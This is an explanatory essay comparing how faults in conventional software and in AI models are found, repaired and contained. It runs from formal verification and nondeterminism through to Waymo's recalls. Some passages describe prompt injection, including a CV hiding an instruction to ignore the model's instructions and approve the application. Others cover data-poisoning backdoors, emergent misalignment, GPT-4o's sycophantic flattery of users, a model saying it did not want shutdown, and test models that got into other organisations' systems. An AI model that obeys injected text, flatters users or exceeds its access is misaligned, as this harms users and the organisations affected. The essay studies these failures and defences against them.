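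The winner settled all 1,080 of these questions, 662 of them by finding a counterexample. But a counterexample may be a point that doesn't correspond to any sentence, and a proof doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box. The box is an exact specification, but it only roughly matches "every way of asking this", and nobody has even a rough equivalent for a chatbot that gives legal advice.

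### Proving safety in a model of the world

Some researchers want to prove things about an AI system's effects, which are what people mostly care about. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a way to do this with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model. They argue that, above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their systems are safe, as the builders of critical infrastructure already do.

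Suppose a driverless car follows another car, both at 30 metres per second. In the world model, both cars brake at exactly 8 metres per second squared, and the second starts braking half a second after the first. A gap of more than 15 metres then provably prevents a collision, because the second car travels 15 metres in that half second. But if the car in front hits a fallen tree and stops dead, the second car needs about 71 metres to stop, so a gap just over 15 metres leads to a crash even though the proof contains no error.

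Small proofs of this kind already exist. In VNN-COMP, two tools settled all 80 questions about whether a network could keep a simulated drone stable. The simulation used another small network to approximate the drone's equations of motion, so the proofs apply only to that approximation.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He thinks that even with such rules, engineers could rarely measure the starting conditions accurately enough for strong guarantees. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes a similar point about biology, where scientists still don't know what much of our RNA does. The speaker welcomes formally verified software but doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety.

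Omohundro, who favours provable safety, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but not his conclusions. He expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade, and AI systems that are much better at mathematics. The second prediction already seems to be coming true, since AI agents now write proofs in Lean. But skill at proving theorems doesn't show whether a world model is accurate.

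Defenders of the programme also appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that if a system is safe in every world the axioms allow, a proof of its safety exists. That condition is strong. If the axioms don't rule out a falling tree, there is no proof that a 15-metre gap is safe, even on a road with no trees.

A better reply to Dickson is that a world model needn't be complete if it is pessimistic enough. An engineer who assumes that the car in front may stop dead at any moment doesn't need to model trees or anything else that might make it stop. The car behind must then keep a gap of 71 metres, which is inconvenient but possible. For a chatbot that talks to millions of people, nobody knows which pessimistic assumptions would cover all the harm its words might do and still let it say anything useful. The programme therefore looks most promising for machines with a narrow job and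 a few measurable dangers.

### Scale and specification

Proofs about networks lag behind proofs about programs for both reasons, but better tools will help much more with scale. Scale is a problem partly because a network comes with no explanation of why it works. The proof of `fill_rows` needed one invariant, which the programmer could supply because they knew why the loop worked. A verifier that has only the weights must search through the cases without such guidance.

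The talk *Provably Safe AI*, also published by FAR.AI, describes a way to recover those reasons. The speaker's team trained a network to add numbers, used an automatic tool to turn what the network had learned into Python code, and proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly. If this worked for large networks, engineers could treat the result like a program written by a person. But addition already has an exact specification, and extracting code from a chatbot wouldn't provide one for good advice.

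A chatbot written by hand would also lack a specification, just as it would face the oracle problem. The ACAS Xu networks show that engineers can prove useful rules about a learned system when they can state them. But written programs also have partial specifications that are worth proving even when nobody can specify the whole, such as the rule against using memory after releasing it. Weights have no obvious counterpart to that rule. The code that runs them can misuse memory, but nobody has managed to state in mathematical terms a rule that a chatbot breaks when it invents a court case.

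## Finding the cause of a failure and making the repair last

Testing and proof both leave some faults that engineers have to repair after users run into them. Suppose a 65-year-old complains about paying 12 pounds. The cinema's programmer reproduces the failure by calling the ticket function with an age of 65, reads the code to find the fault, changes `>` to `>=`, and reruns the old tests. Rerunning them can reveal a *regression*, a failure on something that worked before the change. This all takes a few minutes, but in a larger program any of these steps can take weeks. Kane's claim that engineers can fix software but not AI depends on how much harder each step is for a learned system.

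### Reproducing the failure

A programmer who can reproduce a failure at will can study it and later check that a repair has stopped it. Jim Gray, an engineer at Tandem Computers, described two kinds of fault in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985). A *Bohrbug* causes a failure every time the program receives the same input. A *Heisenbug* seems to vanish when a programmer looks for it. Gray expected testing to remove most Bohrbugs before release, so the faults left in mature software would mainly be Heisenbugs. In logs from the printing software on several dozen Tandem systems, he counted 132 software faults. In all but one case, a backup process took over without hitting the same problem.

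The cinema tills that can sell the last seat twice have a Heisenbug, because anything that slows one till down, such as a debugger, may hide the failure. Tools such as Mozilla's rr record everything that could vary between runs, including when the computer switches from one thread to another, so the programmer can replay a failing run as often as necessary.

Language models have a reputation for being much less repeatable. Some of the variation is deliberate, because chatbots usually pick among the likely tokens at random. Developers can turn off this randomness by always taking the most probable token, which should give the same answer every time but often doesn't. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab (2025) sent a model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with the randomness turned off and got 80 different answers. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*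 (2026) also reports this result. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and the other eight gave it as New York City.

Many engineers had blamed the chips, which do thousands of additions at once and might finish them in an unpredictable order. The lab rejected this explanation because the usual calculation has hardly any steps where the finishing order matters (quoted in Willison, 2025). It traced the variation to the way servers batch requests that arrive from several users at about the same time. The size of the batch affects how the chip splits up long sums, and rounding then makes the totals slightly different. This can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer continues from that token.

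A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The lab rewrote the calculations so that additions happen in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In its speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. Morph puts the overhead at about 34%. So this form of variation came from written code, and engineers removed it by changing that code, but many companies would rather not slow down a chatbot to do the same.

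Exact repetition helps less here than it would with the ticket function. An engineer can now replay the prompt that produced an invented court case, but the next lawyer will word the question differently, so the engineer needs to know how often the model answers such questions wrongly. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 clean runs after a repair to show that a failure rate of 1% has come down. Testing a repair to a Heisenbug that appears once in 100 runs takes the same 300 clean runs, unless the programmer can show from the code why the bug won't come back.

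Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), working with Anthropic, measured how far models' failures vary from run to run in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They divided a model's error into a consistent part, called bias, and a part that varies between runs, called variance:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right ticket price is 8 pounds. A model that always answers 12 has a bias of 4 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 4 half the time and 12 the other half is right on average, so all its error is variance and its incoherence is 1. Both have an average squared error of 16.

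The team found that failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning or took more actions. On hard tasks, larger models were often more incoherent than smaller ones. They weren't necessarily worse, since the ratio also rises if a model's bias falls faster than its variance. Bias and variance need different repairs. Developers can run the model several times and combine the answers to reduce variance without finding its cause, much as Tandem's backup process got past Heisenbugs by trying again. This doesn't help once an agent has taken an action that can't be undone, such as sending the wrong email.

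### Finding the fault in code

Programmers can often locate a fault without understanding it. Suppose the till worked in January but fails in March, after 1,000 changes to its code. The programmer tests the version halfway between. If that version works, the fault came from a later change; otherwise it was already there. Each test halves the number of possible changes, so about ten tests are enough to find the one responsible.

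A company that keeps old versions of a model can use the same method to find which round of training introduced a failure. Searching within that round is much harder. To test half the training data, the company would have to train the model again, which can cost millions of dollars for a large model. If the failure comes from the combined effect of many documents, training on either half alone may not reproduce it.

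Before searching the data, engineers should check whether the fault is in the code. In *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems*, Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023) examined 386 reports from 40 open-source projects that use neural networks and judged 158 not to be real bugs. Of the 228 real bugs, 109 (48%) affected the machine-learning part of the software and 119 affected other parts. Yet the team cites an estimate that the machine-learning part takes only about 10% of development time. About half of these bugs made the program crash, and 39% made it do the wrong thing.

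Repairs to the machine-learning part tended to take more separate changes than other repairs. In a randomly chosen pair with one repair of each kind, the chance that the machine-learning repair took more changes is 34 percentage points higher than the chance that it took fewer. The number of altered lines differed only slightly, and Morovati and colleagues found no clear difference in the number of altered files. These differences are moderate, and nearly all of them concern code that somebody wrote, such as a program that feeds a network tables of the wrong size.

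The method could hardly have detected faults in a model's weights. Lai, Simmons and colleagues (2022) point out in *Comparative analysis of real bugs in open-source Machine Learning projects* that developers who solve a problem by retraining may change no code at all. A researcher who counts altered lines will then record a repair of zero lines or miss it altogether. Such studies are good evidence that AI products contain many ordinary bugs, but they can't establish whether a bad answer from a correctly running model is as easy to repair as those bugs.

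### Three bugs that looked like a worse model

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse, and some suspected the company of weakening them on purpose. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributed the problems to bugs in the software that runs the models.

One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work between servers, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. If a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

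A separate mistake in the settings of some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.

The remaining bug, in a compiler for Google's TPU chips, sometimes caused the software to discard the most probable token. Anthropic's engineers had put in a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, and this exposed the deeper bug. It was a Heisenbug of the sort Gray described, appearing or disappearing depending on which calculations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

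Finding the bugs took weeks because they overlapped and had different symptoms on different machines. Anthropic's regular evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from a single bad token. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen failures. After finding the bugs, the engineers fixed them without retraining any models, by correcting the routing, reversing the faulty settings and replacing the approximate method of choosing tokens with an exact one.

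A bad answer from a chatbot is weak evidence of a fault in the model's weights, because a fault in the compiler, the server settings or the routing may produce much the same answer. By contrast, when a cinema's software charges a customer the wrong price, the fault is probably in the pricing code.

### Tracing an answer to training data or weights

If the code is working properly, engineers can try to find which training examples led to a bad answer. One method, the *influence function*, estimates how much more probable the answer became because a particular document was in the training data. Let L(a) be the loss on the answer and L(d) the loss on the document. Then

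influence of d on a ≈ ∇L(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

Here ∇L(d) is a list with one number for each weight, showing which way that document pushed the weight during training. ∇L(a) is the same list for the answer. If the two lists mostly agree, the document made the answer more likely. H⁻¹ corrects for how changing one weight alters the effect of changing another. For a model with billions of weights, H is far too large to calculate, so researchers approximate it.

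Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied this to models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They asked, for example, why a model had written that it did not want to be shut down. For the largest model, the highest-scoring documents tended to be science fiction in which an AI wants to survive. For smaller models, the highest-scoring documents tended to share words with the answer rather than its theme. Influence was usually spread over many documents, which supports Kane's view that bad behaviour rarely comes from one bad item.

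Some AI failures do have a definite source in the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted documents that taught models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough, whether the model had 600 million weights or 13 billion. A developer who found the documents could remove them and train the model again.

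Other researchers look inside the model while it produces an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied why Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes invents facts about people. They found internal activity that makes the model decline to answer by default, and that familiar names trigger other activity that suppresses this refusal. If a name is familiar but the model has no relevant facts, the refusal can still be suppressed, and the model makes something up. To test this, the researchers switched on the familiar-name activity during a question about an unknown person, and the model invented an answer.

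That is a causal explanation of the kind Kane thought nobody could give. But the team got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each one took a lot of expert work. The explanation also doesn't identify a line of code to correct. The activity that suppresses refusals also lets the model answer questions about people it has information about, so removing it would replace invented facts with needless refusals.

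### Repairs that break something else

Repairs to written programs often fail. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011) studied repairs that programmers had made to four large operating systems after release, including Linux. Between 14.8% and 24.4% of the repairs they sampled were wrong. Timing faults were the hardest to repair, and 39% of those repairs were wrong. In 27% of the wrong repairs, the programmer had never worked on the affected files.

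A repair can also be right but incomplete, as when a programmer corrects the age rule at the till but forgets the copy on the cinema's website. These problems are serious, but programmers can contain them by checking which parts of the program use the code they changed, and by keeping a test with a 65-year-old customer so that nobody reintroduces the old mistake unnoticed. It is roughly true that fixed bugs stay fixed when the repair is well understood and a test protects it.

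For the cinema's fitted formula, an engineer repaired the price by changing b by hand. Suppose the engineer had retrained the formula on new records instead, and the boundary had moved from 65.5 to 63.5:

| Age | Right price | Old formula | Retrained formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 63 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 64 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 65 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 66 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Suppose that, among 10,000 customers without vouchers, 120 are aged 65 and 110 are aged 64. The old formula gave 9,880 of them the right price, and the new one gives 9,890 the right price. Average accuracy has improved, but 110 people who used to pay the right price no longer do.

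Yan, Xiong and colleagues call such cases *negative flips* in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021). The negative flip rate is the share of examples that the old system got right and the new one gets wrong, here 1.1%. The change in accuracy equals the share of newly corrected examples minus the negative flip rate, so a small improvement can hide many corrections and many new errors. Yan and colleagues reduced the number of flips by training the new network to imitate the old one, with extra weight on examples that the old one got right. Averaging several networks also helped. Neither method guarantees that a particular correct answer will stay correct after an update.

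Some researchers have tried to edit weights directly instead of retraining. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They treated one table of weights, W, as a memory. A list of numbers k that represents the tower goes in, and the output Wk leads the model towards "Paris". To get a new output v instead, an engineer can use a simplified version of their formula:

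W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the edit works. For any other input j, however,

W′j = Wj + (v − Wk) × (k·j) / (k·k)

The output for j also changes unless j and k have no overlap. If (k·j)/(k·k) is 0.6, the output for j receives 60% of the change meant for the Eiffel Tower. A model has to represent far more things than there are numbers in each list, so some overlap is unavoidable. Meng and colleagues adjusted the formula to protect common inputs, which reduces the side effects but does not remove them.

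An edit may also spread too little. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* that edited models often failed to update related facts. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome might still recommend the Paris metro to get there. Finding the fault is usually most of the work of repairing a written program, but Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that locating where a model seems to store a fact was little help in choosing which weights to edit.

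*Fine-tuning*, a short round of extra training on selected examples, is the more common way to change a model's behaviour, but it can have surprisingly wide side effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it responded to coding requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model then gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers. The effect did not appear when the training examples contained the same flawed code but the user had asked for it for a computer security class.

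The researchers were adding bad behaviour rather than repairing it, and developers don't usually train a model on sabotaged code. The result still matters for repairs, because repairs use the same training procedure, and nobody looking at the 6,000 examples would have known to test for opinions about enslaving humanity. By contrast, a programmer who changes the age rule in a cinema's till has no reason to expect the change to affect the heating.

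OpenAI met a milder version of this in its own product. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model so flattering that it praised users' bad ideas and encouraged their anger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* described several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automated evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

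Three days later OpenAI began restoring the earlier version. This repair works equally well for written and learned systems, since old weights bring back the old behaviour just as old code does. It also brings back any weaknesses the update was meant to fix. The company's other failing is familiar from ordinary software, where a team with no test for something often breaks it without noticing.

There is also evidence that targeted training works. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) studied emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues had discovered, and showed that fine-tuning the model on a few hundred harmless examples could undo it. In an August 2026 study, automated researchers, which are AI agents that run experiments, mitigated all ten of their target failures. These results make it hard to believe that developers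 can only retrain and hope. If agents can search through possible repairs with little effort, developers can also reject many that cause side effects and keep looking.

But a mitigated failure may still occur, though less often, whereas the corrected ticket function never overcharges a 65-year-old. Success on ten known failures also doesn't show how models respond to untested prompts, which produced both the flattery and the remarks about enslavement. The evidence is consistent with Kane's narrower point that developers can't rule out a failure's return on some untested prompt, but it contradicts him if he meant that they can't repair models at all.

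### Why SQL injection has a root repair

Computer security offers a close comparison, because two well-known attacks look almost identical and only one of them has a complete repair. Suppose the cinema's website lets customers type in an email address to see their bookings. The programmer builds a request in SQL, the language of most databases, by joining pieces of text:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
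```

An attacker types `' OR '1'='1` instead of an address. The database then receives

```
SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'
```

Since 1 always equals 1, the condition holds for every row, and the attacker sees everybody's bookings. This attack is called *SQL injection*. The programmer could reject any address that contains a quotation mark, but that would lock out o'brien@example.com, and attackers might find another trick.

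A *parameterised query* keeps the two parts separate:

```
database.execute("SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE email = ?", [email])
```

The database determines the structure of the request before it reads the address, and treats whatever replaces the question mark as a value to compare. It looks for a customer whose address is literally `' OR '1'='1` and finds none. This reasoning covers every string anyone could type, so the programmer doesn't need to try a list of attacks.

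Even a repair that fixes the root cause has to be applied to every query. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that attackers were using SQL injection from the 1990s and that the attacks peaked around 2010. Safer defaults made them rare only after a decade of break-ins and leaks.

### Whether prompt injection can have one

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote the article in December 2025 because he had met many security professionals who assumed that prompt injection was the same problem. In his example, a recruiter uses a language model to score job applications, and a candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. As with the cinema's bookings, text that should be data acts as an instruction.

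A database engine runs instructions and stores data, so engineers can enforce a boundary between them. A language model, by contrast, receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark where the CV begins, or train the model to give priority to the recruiter, but David C describes such methods as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one. He warns against filters for known phrases, because an attacker can reword "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways. He concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection.

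Experiments so far support him. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting their attacks to each one. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had usually reported attack success rates near zero.

His argument is about the models of 2025, but someone could design a different kind. In *ASIDE*, Zverev and colleagues (2025) altered a model so that the same word has a different internal representation depending on whether it arrives as an instruction or as data. This made the model better at keeping the two apart. The label is reliable because written code applies it, but the model still learned from examples how to use the label, so there is no guarantee like the database's.

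Even a perfect label might not be enough, because people often want a model to act on what it reads. If a user asks an assistant to deal with an email from their manager, and the email asks for last month's figures, the assistant should probably send them, but it shouldn't if the email is from a stranger pretending to be the manager. The request is in the data in both cases. The cinema's database never needs to follow instructions in a customer's email address, which makes the SQL problem much easier to specify and repair.

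Lai and Spring's comparison of crafted inputs with ordinary failures to check inputs is therefore a poor guide to how to fix the problem. David C thinks developers should assume that a model can always be misled and use ordinary code to limit what it can do.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), after press reports of an incident in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the Waymo car had come out of a side street, passed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it.

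NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, attributes the failure to features that Waymo's engineers had designed to stop its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A car could recognise a school bus and stop for it, but then wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off to clear the road while the bus's lights were still flashing.

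Those features had been in the software for some time without causing this problem. It appeared with a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users are about to do. Waymo did not specify in its filing whether the new prediction method was learned from data. Either way, the failure came from a designed rule interacting with new predictions. Regressions in hand-written software often arise the same way, when a change to one part of a program makes an older part fail.

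Waymo's repair followed the usual steps. Its monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and engineers identified the cause in October. They changed the software so that avoiding an obstruction no longer takes priority over staying still for a school bus, and installed the new version on the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 police citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

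The school district in Austin, Texas, had already complained in a letter on 20 November of 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. The Washington Times reported that five of them happened after Waymo told the district it had updated the software. Some of the five may have involved cars that did not yet have the update, since the installation had finished only three days before the letter. But Education Week (2026) reported in January that violations in Austin had continued after the recall.

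The local counts also start too early to fit the explanation neatly. Austin's begins in the first week of classes in August, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, and Education Week reported nine cases in Atlanta since May. The new release can't have caused any cases that happened before it reached the cars. Waymo also said, in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, that it had worked with the district to collect data on different light patterns. That would help the cars recognise a bus's signals, which is a separate problem from deciding when to move off.

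The best-documented later case had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up children. Its software then sent a question to a human assistant in Novi, Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

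The November update could have worked perfectly and still not have prevented this. The car moved because a person gave it false information, not to avoid blocking the bus. To a bystander, the two failures look the same. NHTSA had asked Waymo on 3 December to describe the role of remote assistants and the rules for deciding when a car may proceed past a stopped bus.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date on which Waymo said the remedy was complete. The regulator is investigating whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's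 *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the query is not a finding against the company and that the total number of incidents is not public.

Without the total, "most" is hard to interpret. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the remedy. If incidents then continued at half the monthly rate, after four months there would be as many after the remedy as before it. The number of Waymo cars on the road and the number of cameras on school buses also affect the count. The figures do show that the update did not end illegal passes. To judge whether the repair failed, NHTSA will have to sort the later incidents by cause and see how many, if any, involve the rule about blocking other vehicles.

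Waymo has had to make similar repairs for problems besides school buses. In June 2026 it recalled its software over the cars' behaviour around construction zones, having restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes. It began installing an update on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and others had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Stopping for a police officer and then setting off too soon is much like stopping for a school bus and then setting off too soon. If the causes are related, the school bus repair will have corrected one case of a more general fault in how the cars decide when to go.

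## Limiting the harm from failures that testing missed

Engineers can fix only the faults they have found, so they also try to design systems that limit the damage from failures nobody foresaw. Most of these precautions are older than today's AI, and some suit learned systems better than others.

### Redundancy and shared mistakes

An airliner has at least two engines because two engines seldom wear out at the same moment. But software doesn't wear out, and two copies of a program share every fault. Ariane 5 carried a backup guidance computer that ran the same software as the main one, and a number too large for that software to handle stopped both computers within a tenth of a second of each other.

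In *N-version programming*, separate teams each write a program from the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and explains that it was mostly limited to safety-critical systems because writing everything several times is expensive.

The benefit depends on whether the versions fail on different inputs. Suppose two systems each fail with probability p, and harm results only if both fail at once. If ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

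P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

For two systems that each fail on 1% of inputs, this gives:

| Correlation (ρ) | Both fail on | Roughly one input in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 900 |
| 1 (always together) | 1% | 100 |

If two systems each fail 1% of the time and their failures have a correlation of 0.1, an engineer who assumed the failures were independent would underestimate the risk of both failing together by a factor of about eleven. Both would still fail together only about one-ninth as often as one system alone would fail.

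*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the versions were individually very reliable, but that several failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. The 1986 paper rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, but only for "the particular problem that was programmed" (quoted by the engineer Jack Ganssle).

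Programmers who never meet can make the same mistake because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose version fails on input x. If two programmers work separately, their versions both fail with probability

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over all inputs and Var is the variance. Independence predicts only the first term, so it's right only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee set out this argument in 1985. At the cinema, suppose that one programmer in ten types `>` for `>=`, and that 1% of customers are 65 and have no voucher. An average version then overcharges 0.1% of customers. Independence predicts that two versions will both overcharge one customer in a million, but the true figure is one in 10,000.

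Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. A different programming problem might well produce less correlation. But an engineer who wants to rely on independence for a critical system has to show it for that system. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that no experiment can do this at the failure rates such systems require. Observing how often two versions fail together takes about as much testing time as measuring the failure rate of the whole system.

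### Language models that give the same wrong answer

According to Shape of Code, language models have made code so easy to produce that people are again experimenting with writing several versions of the same program. The versions may have less in common if different models write them, but different models often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models in pairs, using questions that both models in a pair got wrong. The two often chose the same wrong answer. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, both missed about 22% of the questions in one collection and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors. A company that replaces both a model and its checker with more accurate ones may therefore see fewer mistakes,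 but the checker may catch a smaller share of them.

Multiple-choice tests somewhat exaggerate agreement between models because they offer only a few wrong answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) allowed for this by comparing agreement with what random choice would produce. Of more than 12,000 questions, 160 were failed by all 37 models. If the models had chosen at random among nine wrong options, about 23% would be expected to pick the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%. Some of this agreement may not reflect shared errors, since the answer key may be wrong for a question that every model "fails".

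Shared errors limited the benefit of voting in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer in 87% of cases on average. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and failed independently, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

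Redundancy therefore has the same weakness in written and learned systems. A second language model is still useful as a check, but a checker that works in a completely different way is less likely to share the first model's mistakes. For example, Lean's kernel checks a language model's proof by fixed rules, so how plausible the proof sounds has no effect on the result.

### Limits in the code around a model

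Suppose the cinema adds a chatbot that can give refunds. If the model can pay any sum to any bank card, one misleading prompt could be very expensive. A more careful engineer lets the model do no more than name a booking, and leaves the rest to written code:

```
def refund(booking, user):
    if booking.owner != user or booking.refunded or booking.film_started:
        return "refused"
    pay(booking.card, booking.price)
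    booking.refunded = True
    return "paid"
```

The value of `user` comes from the login system, so the model can't change it. Whatever a customer types, the function can only refund the price of an unused ticket to the card that paid for it. An engineer can check this by reading six lines of code, without knowing anything about the model's weights, and the conclusion holds even for prompts nobody has tried. The code can still contain an ordinary bug. If two calls arrive at the same moment, both may pass the check that the booking hasn't been refunded, and the customer will be paid twice. This is the same timing fault as in the example of the two tills, and it can be fixed in a similar way.

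David C recommends limits of this kind, which he calls deterministic safeguards, against prompt injection. He advises designers to plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. He also passes on a rule from a discussion between two developers that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that opens an email from a stranger would then lose access to any tool the stranger isn't allowed to use. If the remaining risk is too high, he says, the task may be a bad use for a language model.

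David C also points to a more elaborate design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025). One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another reads the emails or web pages but has no tools. Conventional code runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can block the program from sending a file to an address that appeared in a stranger's email. Because the plan is fixed before any email can influence it, the design is poorly suited to requests such as "do whatever my manager asks in this email".

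### Actions that are too varied for rules

The refund function works because the cinema can list what its chatbot may do with money, but it can't list every statement the chatbot is allowed to make. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him false information about discounts for bereaved travellers. No fixed rule can identify every false promise in ordinary English. The airline could have restricted the chatbot to approved sentences, but then it would have had little reason to use a language model.

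An agent that writes and runs its own programs presents a similar problem, because a command that deletes a folder may be a disaster or exactly what the user wanted. Developers who can't write rules for individual actions can still limit where the agent acts, by giving it copies of files or disconnecting it from the internet. In November 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* reported that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier disclosed that test versions of their models had got into other organisations' online systems. Cutting off all access is easier to specify than a list of forbidden websites, but an agent without the internet can't look anything up online or do much of the work people want from it.

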